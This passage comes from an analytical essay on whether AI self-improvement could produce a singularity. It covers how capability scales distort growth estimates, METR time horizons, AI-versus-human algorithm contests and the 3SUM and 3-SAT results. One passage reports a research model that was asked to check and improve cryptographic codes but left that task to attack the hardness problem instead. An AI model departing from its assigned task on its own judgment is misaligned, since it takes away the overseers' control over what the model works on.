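When $A$ measures efficiency, an explosion means that the same hardware can run more and more copies of an AI researcher, none of which has to be more intelligent than the original. Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". Economists prefer to model this kind of explosion because computing costs are much easier to measure than intelligence. Ord regards the result as roughly a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if the other assumptions hold, and a shortage of experiments could make real progress slower than the model predicts.

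Efficiency gains may also depend on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large systems, compared with 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals computing power multiplied by itself or by the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If computing power stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms get. A more harmless explanation for the pattern might be that laboratories expected to keep growing and so looked for algorithms that suit large systems.

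Cunningham and colleagues model capability separately from efficiency. More efficient software raises capability, which raises research effort, which makes the software more efficient. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1: the ratio $r$, the response of capability to efficiency, and the response of research effort to capability. They take $r$ to be 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). To sustain acceleration, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

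Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points over the relevant period, so the reported productivity gain works out at about 9 per cent a point. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on $r$. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. If research inputs still triple, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent a point, which the reported fourfold productivity gain would exceed. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point, below both thresholds.

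## How the choice of capability scale changes the result

Both thresholds are percentages per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the size of a point is a convention. The result doesn't depend on that convention because the index appears twice in the calculation. If Epoch doubled every score, efficiency growth by a factor of $e$ would add 13 points instead of 6.5. This would halve both the increase in research effort required per point and the increase each point actually produces. Most growth models instead put $A$ directly into an equation, so their results can depend on how somebody turned a ranking of AI systems into numbers.

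### From a ranking to a number

People may disagree about how to rank the systems. Ord gives the example of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, a system that learns from very little data could rank above one that solves more problems. People who agreed on the ranking would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

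An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, adds a true zero, so one thing can be twice as hot as another. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that measures of AI capability are roughly reliable as rankings and little more. But saying that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, and saying that one model is ten times better than another requires a ratio scale.

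Chess ratings show how much the result depends on the scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Ord points out that the Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with some constants added. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose, ignoring draws, a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

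| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Over the same games, a chess program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its share of wins levels off. Someone who reports that chess programs improve only linearly could just as well report that they improve exponentially.

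The odds of winning are arguably the natural scale for capability in a game, because the aim is to win, but not outside games. If one model beats another on a coding test 99.9 per cent of the time, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at coding.

The Epoch index works much like Elo, with benchmarks as the opponents. It assumes that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

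where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ describe how hard benchmark $b$ is and how sharply it separates models. The function $\sigma$ is a standard S-shaped curve, the logistic. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model that scores 27 per cent is one unit below the benchmark and a model that scores 88 per cent is two units above it, so the models are three units apart.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that the sizes of these gaps come from the assumed curve, and that other curves can fit benchmark data equally well. If each benchmark may have its own rising curve, the data determine little beyond the order of the models. Models' index scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97, so replacing scores with ranks changes little. Rank is a bad measure of progress, though, because a laboratory could climb a hundred places by splitting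 one large upgrade into a hundred releases.

### What survives a change of scale

Taking logarithms is the most common change of scale. If $B = \ln A$, each rule for the growth of $A$ implies a rule for the growth of $B$.

| Rule for $A$ | Rule for $B$ | Growth of $A$ | Growth of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $dA/dt = A$ | $dB/dt = 1$ | Exponential | Linear |
| $dA/dt = A\ln A$ | $dB/dt = B$ | Double exponential | Exponential |
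| $dA/dt = A^2$ | $dB/dt = e^B$ | Singular | Singular |

Growth that is exponential or faster than exponential on one capability scale may not be on another. Singular growth stays singular on a logarithmic scale, because if $A$ passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one has a singularity, the other has one at the same moment.

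Changing the capability scale can change the exponent without changing when the singularity occurs. For example, a power law with an exponent of 1.2 can start at 1 and become infinite at year ten. On the logarithmic scale, it becomes $dB/dt = 0.5e^{0.2B}$, whose elasticity is $0.2B$ rather than a constant 1.2. This elasticity stays below 1 until $B$ reaches 5, about 6.3 years from the start. Checking for an elasticity above 1 on this scale would therefore miss the singularity for most of the decade, even though it still occurs at year ten.

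Requiring the measures to be similar excludes some scales that rank systems in the right order. Suppose someone labels each level of capability with the number of years AI took to reach it. The labels rise by exactly one a year however fast AI improves, so all progress looks linear. If $A$ becomes infinite at year ten, the labels only approach 10. Nobody would seriously use this scale, but any score with a maximum, such as the parity score or universal intelligence, also stays finite when an unlimited measure becomes infinite.

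Ord gives a more realistic case, in which $A$ measures computing efficiency and $B$ covers a broad range of abilities. Unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but it might not help much on tasks without automatically checkable answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks that have them. Efficiency could then become infinite while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

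### Infinities that come from the scale

The physicist Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity, unlike the one at the centre, was an artefact of the coordinates, or a coordinate singularity. Ord applies the term to measures of AI and gives the example of mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability.

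Suppose an AI agent makes one decision a minute and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, so it fails every 10 minutes on average. Now suppose its error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Decisions right | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 99% | 100 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

After $m$ months the mean time between failures is $100/(10-m)$ minutes, which goes to infinity as $m$ approaches 10. The curve's slope is proportional to the square of its height, so its exponent is 2. Yet the agent's failure rate falls by the same small amount every month, and at month ten the agent stops making this kind of mistake.

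Chess has already come close to this. The best programs would never lose to a human, however many games they played, so their strength relative to any human is infinite on the Bradley-Terry scale. Few people would call them infinitely better at chess, though. They find moves that no human would, but they win so reliably mainly because a player at that level has to make a clear mistake to lose, and the programs don't make such mistakes.

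### METR's time horizon

The best-known chart of AI progress uses a measure of this type. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The organisation times skilled people on most of them, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve amounts to

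$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^k,$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ is how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

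The formula shows how the horizon could become infinite. If $k$ is 1, a model that completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 9 hours. At 99 per cent the horizon is 99 hours, at 99.9 per cent 999 hours, and at 100 per cent infinite. Ord concludes that an infinite horizon would mean only that the model is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they are. The model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A longer horizon also doesn't by itself make the feedback loop faster, because the horizon measures task length, not speed.

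Very long horizons are hard to measure. Testing a horizon of 999 hours requires single tasks that would each take a person about half a working year, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

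*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff found useful. With a gap like this, the time horizon on checkable tasks could grow to infinity without broader ability following it.

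Even within the old range, the figures are rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The estimates also depend more on the analysis as models solve more of the suite. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

Hours of human time are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, even though they look like a ratio scale because they have a true zero. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from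 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A sudden jump in the time-horizon chart could occur because longer tasks are barely harder over that range, even if the models haven't suddenly improved.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out an odd consequence of treating hours as units of capability, which is that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. The essay treats the steep horizon chart and the nearly straight Epoch chart as essentially the same picture on different vertical scales.

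The doubling time of the horizon is more dependable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with the length of the task would change it. Such an error would arise if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

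METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. This is only weak evidence against a singularity in the horizon, because the two curves look alike early on. Even a good hyperbolic fit would not have shown that an intelligence explosion was coming, because steady gains in reliability can produce a hyperbola (see the table of failures).

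### Testing a canonical measure

Jafari and colleagues try to settle the choice of scale by fixing a canonical one. For a single benchmark, let $L$ be the system's loss, a measure of its errors. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the loss at some reference date and $L^*$ the lowest loss possible, which must be above zero. Their capability measure is then

$$A = \ln\frac{L_{\text{ref}}}{L^*} - \ln\frac{L}{L^*} = \ln\frac{L_{\text{ref}}}{L}.$$

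With several benchmarks, $A$ is a weighted average of such terms. It is zero at the reference date and rises by about 0.69 each time the loss halves.

The floor $L^*$ cancels out of the formula but still sets the measure's finite maximum, $\ln(L_{\text{ref}}/L^*)$. With a loss of 0.5 at the reference date and a floor of 0.05, that maximum is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

Capability no longer has a maximum if we change its definition slightly, to $\ln\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L^*}{L - L^*}$, which measures only the loss above the floor.

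| Loss | Canonical measure | Measure based on loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 0.051 | 2.28 | 6.11 |
| 0.05 | 2.30 | infinite |

Both measures use the same data and rank all systems in the same order, but a system that reaches the error floor has a singularity on only one of them. The infinity would be a coordinate singularity, caused by the choice of scale, since the system has only run out of avoidable errors.

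Multiplying the capability measure by a constant is harmless. Adding a constant does not change the date of a singularity, but it does change the elasticity of growth, which is the quantity Jafari and colleagues propose to test. They also claim that neither operation changes any qualitative result, and that the elasticity does not depend on the benchmark weights or on how one rescales the losses.

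Take $dA/dt = A^2$, which has an elasticity of 2 everywhere, and shift the scale by 10, so that $B = A + 10$. Then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = (B-10)^2, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{2B}{B-10}.$$

At $A = 1$, adding 10 gives $B = 11$ and an elasticity of 22, while subtracting 0.9 gives an elasticity of 0.2. The system is the same in both cases and blows up at the same time, but an elasticity of 22 would suggest explosive growth and 0.2 would suggest growth that dies out. The effect fades as capability rises, and at $A = 1{,}000$ the scale shifted by 10 gives an elasticity of 2.02.

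Elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, so it needs a scale with a true zero, but the canonical scale's zero is just the level of capability on the reference date. Two teams that chose different dates could measure the same system with the same benchmarks and disagree about whether its elasticity was above 1. The paper also advises analysts to check that two separate sets of benchmarks give matching elasticities, which is good advice because elasticity depends on these choices.

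### Why local measurements cannot settle the question

Agreement on the scale would still leave a problem of noise. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the elasticity over a moving window of time and testing whether it exceeds 1. They give a formula for the number of independent measurements this takes:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\delta\,\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the true elasticity is above 1, $\sigma$ is the noise in log growth speed, and $\tau$ is the spread of log capability within the window. The number $z$ gets larger as the acceptable risks of a false alarm and a miss get smaller.

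Suppose the true elasticity is 1.2, each measured speed is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and capability rises evenly on a logarithmic scale by a factor of 2.7 within the window. Testers would need about 460 measurements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the elasticity exceeds 1, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. On the curve that becomes infinite at year ten, the first 2.7-fold rise takes 1.8 years, so they would need an independent measurement every day and a half. Testing more often also makes each measured speed less accurate, because capability changes less over a shorter interval and the same error in the scores distorts that change more.

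Perfect measurements would not be enough either. Let $A_1$ be the level that AI has reached today. The blow-up time splits into two parts:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{A_1}\frac{dA}{f(A)} + \int_{A_1}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The integral up to $A_1$ is the time that has already passed, which is always finite. Whether $t^*$ is finite therefore depends only on the integral above $A_1$, where no data exist. Ord calls the blow-up condition a global property because faster growth over one range of capability can make up for slow growth over another.

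For example, suppose that growth starts at 50 per cent a year and has an exponent of 0.8 until capability reaches 1,000, then an exponent of 1.2. Capability takes about 30 years to reach 1,000. An accurate test during those years would measure an elasticity below 1, but a singularity still occurs around year 70. Jafari and colleagues would certify such a system as safe from blow-up only if they also had an upper limit on growth at every capability level, but they estimate that limit from the same data.

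Generation time avoids the dispute about scales, because time has agreed units. Extrapolation is still a problem, since the early loops look the same whether or not generation time later reaches a minimum. Ord suggests also asking how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far generation time could fall. That last question is partly about training runs and chip factories, which engineers can study directly without waiting for data from later loops.

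## Tests of AI systems against human designers

A contest that gives people and a machine the same problem at the same time can test design parity, where the machine's average score at designing algorithms is at least as high as people's. The comparison requires only knowing whose score is higher, not by how much, so it doesn't need the capability scales that growth models do. The result still depends on the problems, the people who take part, and how much time and computing power each side has.

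### Programming contests

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly programming competition in Tokyo, closely resemble the setting of the parity condition. Contestants read a problem and write a program, which a server scores automatically. The heuristic division has one open-ended problem whose best possible answer is impractical to find, and the highest score wins. The algorithm division has several mathematical problems that require exact, efficient solutions.

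OpenAI entered a model in the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it ran for ten hours without help, under the same rules as the human contestants. It finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak scored 1.81 trillion points and the model 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5 per cent. The model beat the other 11 finalists, so whether it had reached parity with human designers depends on which finalist is the baseline.

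Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic contest at the 2026 finals over two days, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. The system then entered the algorithm division, for which OpenAI's models had not been good enough a year earlier. In seven hours it solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

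AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points for the five problems as 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500, so two problems carried 60 per cent of the total. These weights did not affect who won, because the AI system solved all five problems and would have beaten every finalist under any weights that counted all of them. They could have decided the winner if the results had been mixed.

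This is strong evidence of parity with the best human contestants, though only on problems of this kind. Six problems is a tiny sample, but the gap was wide and the baseline was very high. The problems were new, so the system couldn't have memorised the answers. The contest was also announced in advance, so OpenAI, which had lost in public the year before, could not choose to publicise only a win.

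Even with equal time, however, a person and a program may have unequal resources. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bars submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., when people, unlike programs, have to sleep. Spending can also differ. In an ordinary AtCoder contest with 804 participants, an agent from the company Sakana AI came first using \$1,300 of computing on several leading models. At \$100 an hour, the same money would buy 13 hours of an expert's work, so a comparison at equal cost might give a person several extra hours.

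### An algorithm that specialists had looked for

The setter of a problem in the algorithm division normally knows a solution. A harder test is to find an algorithm that nobody has.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator to score the results. One success was in multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen had found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method twice takes 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

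In October 2026, a later AI system's result of much greater theoretical importance became public. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) wrote up the system's faster algorithms for two standard problems in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had reduced these by less than any fixed power of $n$, and many theorists had assumed that nothing better was possible. The new algorithms take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps.

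Both depend on a faster way to multiply two matrices when only some entries of the product are needed. Each entry combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other. If the rows are short, one can compute the needed entries one by one, or use a fast method to compute the whole product. The new method shares work between the needed entries without computing the rest.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give the clearest version of the trick. Call the wanted entry $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$, and add a third pair of numbers, $a_3 = 0$ and $b_3 = -(b_1 + b_2)$. Whatever values $r$, $s$ and the three $t$s have,

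$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(r+a_j)(t_j+b_j) + (s-a_j)\,t_j\big] - (r+s)(t_1+t_2+t_3).$$

This replaces two multiplications with seven. But because $r$, $s$ and the $t$s can be anything, one can choose them so that the six products inside the sum also help compute other entries. Only the product after the minus sign is used for a single entry.

If each shared product serves 100 entries, there are 60 shared products for every 1,000 positions in the output. If 100 of those positions are wanted, computing them one by one takes 200 multiplications, while the new rule takes at most 160 (60 shared and 100 private). Applying the rule again to blocks within blocks compounds the saving. However, preparing the shared products takes extra additions, which is one reason the method needs very large matrices with short rows.

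Theorists had already spent years linking the matrix problem to 3SUM and APSP through reductions, which are procedures for turning one problem into another. They mostly used reductions to argue that problems were hard. If 3SUM is hard, for example, then any problem whose fast solution would also solve 3SUM quickly must be hard too. Reductions are also algorithms, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out, so the faster solution to the matrix problem gave faster solutions to 3SUM, APSP and a long list of other problems.

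None of this makes a computer faster today. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM algorithm saves a factor of $n^{0.0008}$, which is under 2 per cent for a billion numbers. The number of steps would halve only for a list of about $2^{1250}$ numbers, or a 1 followed by 376 zeros. The constant factors are also enormous. The old algorithm would get a higher score from a function that measured running time on inputs of practical size, but the new one is a breakthrough if the score is based on growth for very large inputs.

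### What the model did and what people did

An Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to look into open problems in the theory of cryptography. One concerned codes whose security depends on a problem related to 3SUM being hard to solve. The model was asked to check and improve these codes, but instead it found an algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens (words and fragments of words) during the session, with no human input.

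Anthropic then shared the algorithm with the two specialists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified it, replaced one of the model's reductions with known ones, and added a version that answers queries as they arrive. They also used Claude to help with writing and to check details. After they finished, an Anthropic model turned the main results into proofs that the program Lean could check.

A footnote gives an unusually direct comparison with human designers. Before this work, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to exploit sparse outputs in this way, using a different and more famous set of matrix identities, without success. The model used a less fashionable identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Knowing that two of the world's leading specialists had the general idea and did not make it work is much more informative than knowing only that the problem was open. The comparison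 isn't a controlled test, since nobody recorded how long they had spent on it.

The model also depended on Schönhage's identity, Don Coppersmith's recursive use of it in 1982, and the reductions, all of which came from people. Any human who had solved the problem would also have depended on earlier human work, so a fair baseline gives both sides access to the same results.

### Faster algorithms for 3-SAT

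Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science since 1999. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains the relevant problem, 3-SAT, using a row of $n$ on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. For example, a rule might require that switch 4 be on or switch 7 be off. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule.

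Trying every setting of $n$ switches takes $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 switches. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fixed fraction of $n$, and the hypothesis was that nobody could do better. In the new algorithms, the fraction shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

The exponent for Anthropic's algorithm shrinks extremely slowly because of how the algorithm is structured. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it as a method for adding up a network of tables in which every two tables share some bits. Brute force tries every setting of the shared bits. The algorithm instead rewrites the requirement that the tables agree as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which takes little computation to add up in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the merged network. Each extra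 level squares the number of tables and, in the best version, multiplies the exponent by $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

| Levels | Number of tables | Exponent, as a share of brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 0.5 |
| 4 | $2^{64}$ | 0.25 |
| 6 | $2^{256}$ | 0.125 |

With $m$ rules, the running time is about $2^{cm/\sqrt{\log m}}$ for some constant $c$. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so halving the exponent requires raising the number of tables to the fourth power.

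Both companies' papers state that the algorithms are not meant to be run. Majdoddin calculated how large a problem must be before they beat the best existing methods. For Anthropic's published algorithm, counting valid settings when there are as many rules as switches, the threshold was $2^{33858}$ rules. He reduced this to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His estimate for OpenAI's algorithm is about 2 to the power of 44 billion. He also proved that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can beat existing methods on 3-SAT in general below about $2^{6000}$ switches. A practical version would need a new idea as well as better engineering.

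Even in theory, the improvement is narrower than the headlines suggest. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker hypothesis could replace the old one for many purposes. The weaker hypothesis rules out running times such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$, which neither of the new algorithms achieves.

People contributed little to finding either algorithm. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, three scientists then spent ten days making the proof readable. Anthropic's model reached almost the same result on the same day as OpenAI's. Two separate successes make it less likely that either was a fluke,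 although the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis earlier that month may have prompted both companies to try.

### Why open problems are a biased test

If a test consists of open problems, the human score in the parity condition, $Q(H)$, is zero because people have not solved any of them. A machine that solves a single problem therefore passes.

Comparing a machine with people only on problems that people have left open can be misleading. For example, if people and a machine each solve 100 of 200 problems, and which ones the machine solves is unrelated to which ones people solve, the machine will solve about 50 of the 100 problems that people left open. It beats people by about 50 to 0 on those problems but loses by about 100 to 50 on the ones people solved, even though the two are equally good across all 200. A tester who wanted to use research problems would have to draw them from a fixed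 source before either side had tried them, which is roughly what a programming contest does.

Publishing only the successes adds a second bias. If a company gives a model 1,000 open problems and the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each, it should solve about ten. Those ten solutions alone would make the model look highly capable, even though it would fail on about 99 out of 100 new problems. The length of the session that solved 3SUM doesn't show how many other sessions produced nothing.

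UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians set up by OpenAI recommended that AI companies publish the missing details of how they selected the tasks, along with proofs in Lean. The panel also advised against choosing individual experts for early access, because this gives unequal access and lets a company benefit from the experts' reputations. Success rates would be more useful for judging parity than another spectacular result, and unlike isolated successes, they would show how fast the models are improving.

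A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful when answers are easy to check, because its owner can run it many times. A fair test would then compare its results with what people could have done on the same total budget, including the cost of the failed runs.

Open problems have the advantage that their answers can't have been in the model's training data. Such contamination is a serious problem for ordinary benchmarks, because a model may have memorized a solution that it appears to work out. Nobody had published a truly faster algorithm for 3SUM, so a model could have memorized only the ingredients. This protection ended when the algorithm was published. Any model trained after October 2026 may have been trained on the paper, so 3SUM can no longer test whether a model could have found the algorithm itself.

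### How much computing a result may cost

The amounts of computing behind recent results differ so much that they are hard to compare. The 3SUM session stayed within 16 million tokens. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was said to have taken up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

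The human side of the comparison is no clearer. Specialists had worked on 3SUM and APSP for decades, but only part-time, and many assumed that no polynomial improvement existed, which gave them little reason to spend years looking for one. A group of well-paid specialists who had been told in 2020 that a faster algorithm existed might have found it, but nobody can now run that experiment. The machine may have succeeded partly because it was cheap enough to run on a problem that people had given up on.

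This hardly weakens the singularity argument, which depends on whether the machine can take over the work, and being willing to try unpromising ideas that take little effort to test is part of being good at design. It is, however, a reason not to treat the result as proof that the model is better than people at any given step of reasoning.

### Answers that are easy to check

In both the contests and the October results, a program could check the answers. AtCoder's server scored the entries, and Lean checked the proofs. Automatic checking lets a system try an enormous number of ideas and keep only those that work.

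The evidence is much less impressive where there is no checker. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that AI systems use to improve, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own evaluation of its work at the bottom, and find that the systems improve most where the signal is strongest. They cite an influential finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, repeated revision mainly made the text more fluent and did much less to fix errors in the draft.

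Much of the design work in AI research cannot be checked quickly. Whoever decides which project deserves a month of a team's time may not know for a year whether the choice was wise. Chen and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of judging whether a proposed direction is good from the difficulty of deciding what deserves to be evaluated at all. Better evaluators could help with the first, but ranking evaluators does not address the second.

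Klainerman, a mathematician, puts the objection more strongly. He grants that AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding agent, can improve parts of the machinery they learn with, but he argues that people still supply the objectives. He asks what objective would have led a machine to calculus or the theory of evolution. He compares Niels Abel, who proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why in the 1830s with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. A test that checked only whether a proof was correct would score them equally, although mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original argument and still use Galois's ideas every day.

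This is a fair criticism of the tests, but whether it is also a good argument against design parity depends on the work. Plenty of useful engineering, perhaps most of it, is making a known thing faster or cheaper, and an Abel would do very well at that. The 3SUM session is also weak evidence against the view that machines only pursue the objectives they are given, since the model left its assigned task for a more important one. However, it did not have to work out that the problem was important, because specialists had already explained why in dozens of papers.

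### People who use the machines

Human baselines that involve no AI are getting hard to find. Karingula and Lovett published their simpler proof for 3SUM and APSP on 14 October, soon after the original appeared. They directed a large group of AI agents to search for simplifications, and refined the argument with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Majdoddin wrote his analysis of the 3-SAT algorithm with two Claude models. They searched for proofs, ran the calculations and drafted the text, while he chose the questions and which of their proposed directions to follow. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), which builds on the same breakthrough, also used Codex for parts of its mathematics.

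These teams produced results the original sessions had not. Majdoddin's changes greatly reduced the size at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes worthwhile. Karingula and Lovett got a weaker exponent, but their proof is much easier to follow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams likewise left out some slightly faster algorithms they had generated with Claude, because those were significantly more complicated. Simplicity greatly helps the next person who wants to improve an algorithm, but a score based only on the exponent doesn't measure it.

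People may well still add something, but these papers can't establish that because they had no control. A control experiment would give the same models the same goal, such as "make this simpler" or "make this practical", with the same budget but no human direction, and compare the results. If the models did as well alone, the human contribution was only the choice of goal. This experiment would take few resources compared with the original discoveries, and it corresponds to the strict version of the parity test, in which people may use the machine they are competing against.

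The problems would also need to change, since neither contest puzzles nor the limits of 3-SAT are representative of the work of building the next AI system. Knowing that 3SUM takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps, for example, will not shorten a training run. AlphaEvolve's less celebrated work is more relevant, because some of the algorithms it improved were used to train the language model inside it.

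## Measuring the improvement loop inside AI laboratories

AlphaEvolve improved some of the algorithms used to train the language model inside it, so AI is already helping to improve AI. Showing that this loop is cause for concern would require evidence that AI's help makes the next model better than it would otherwise have been, and that this model then gives more help to its successor. Laboratories publish many figures on how much of the work AI does, but few on how much that work improves their models.

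### Which contributions count

Leading AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only to AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, which counts as RSI under the broad definition.

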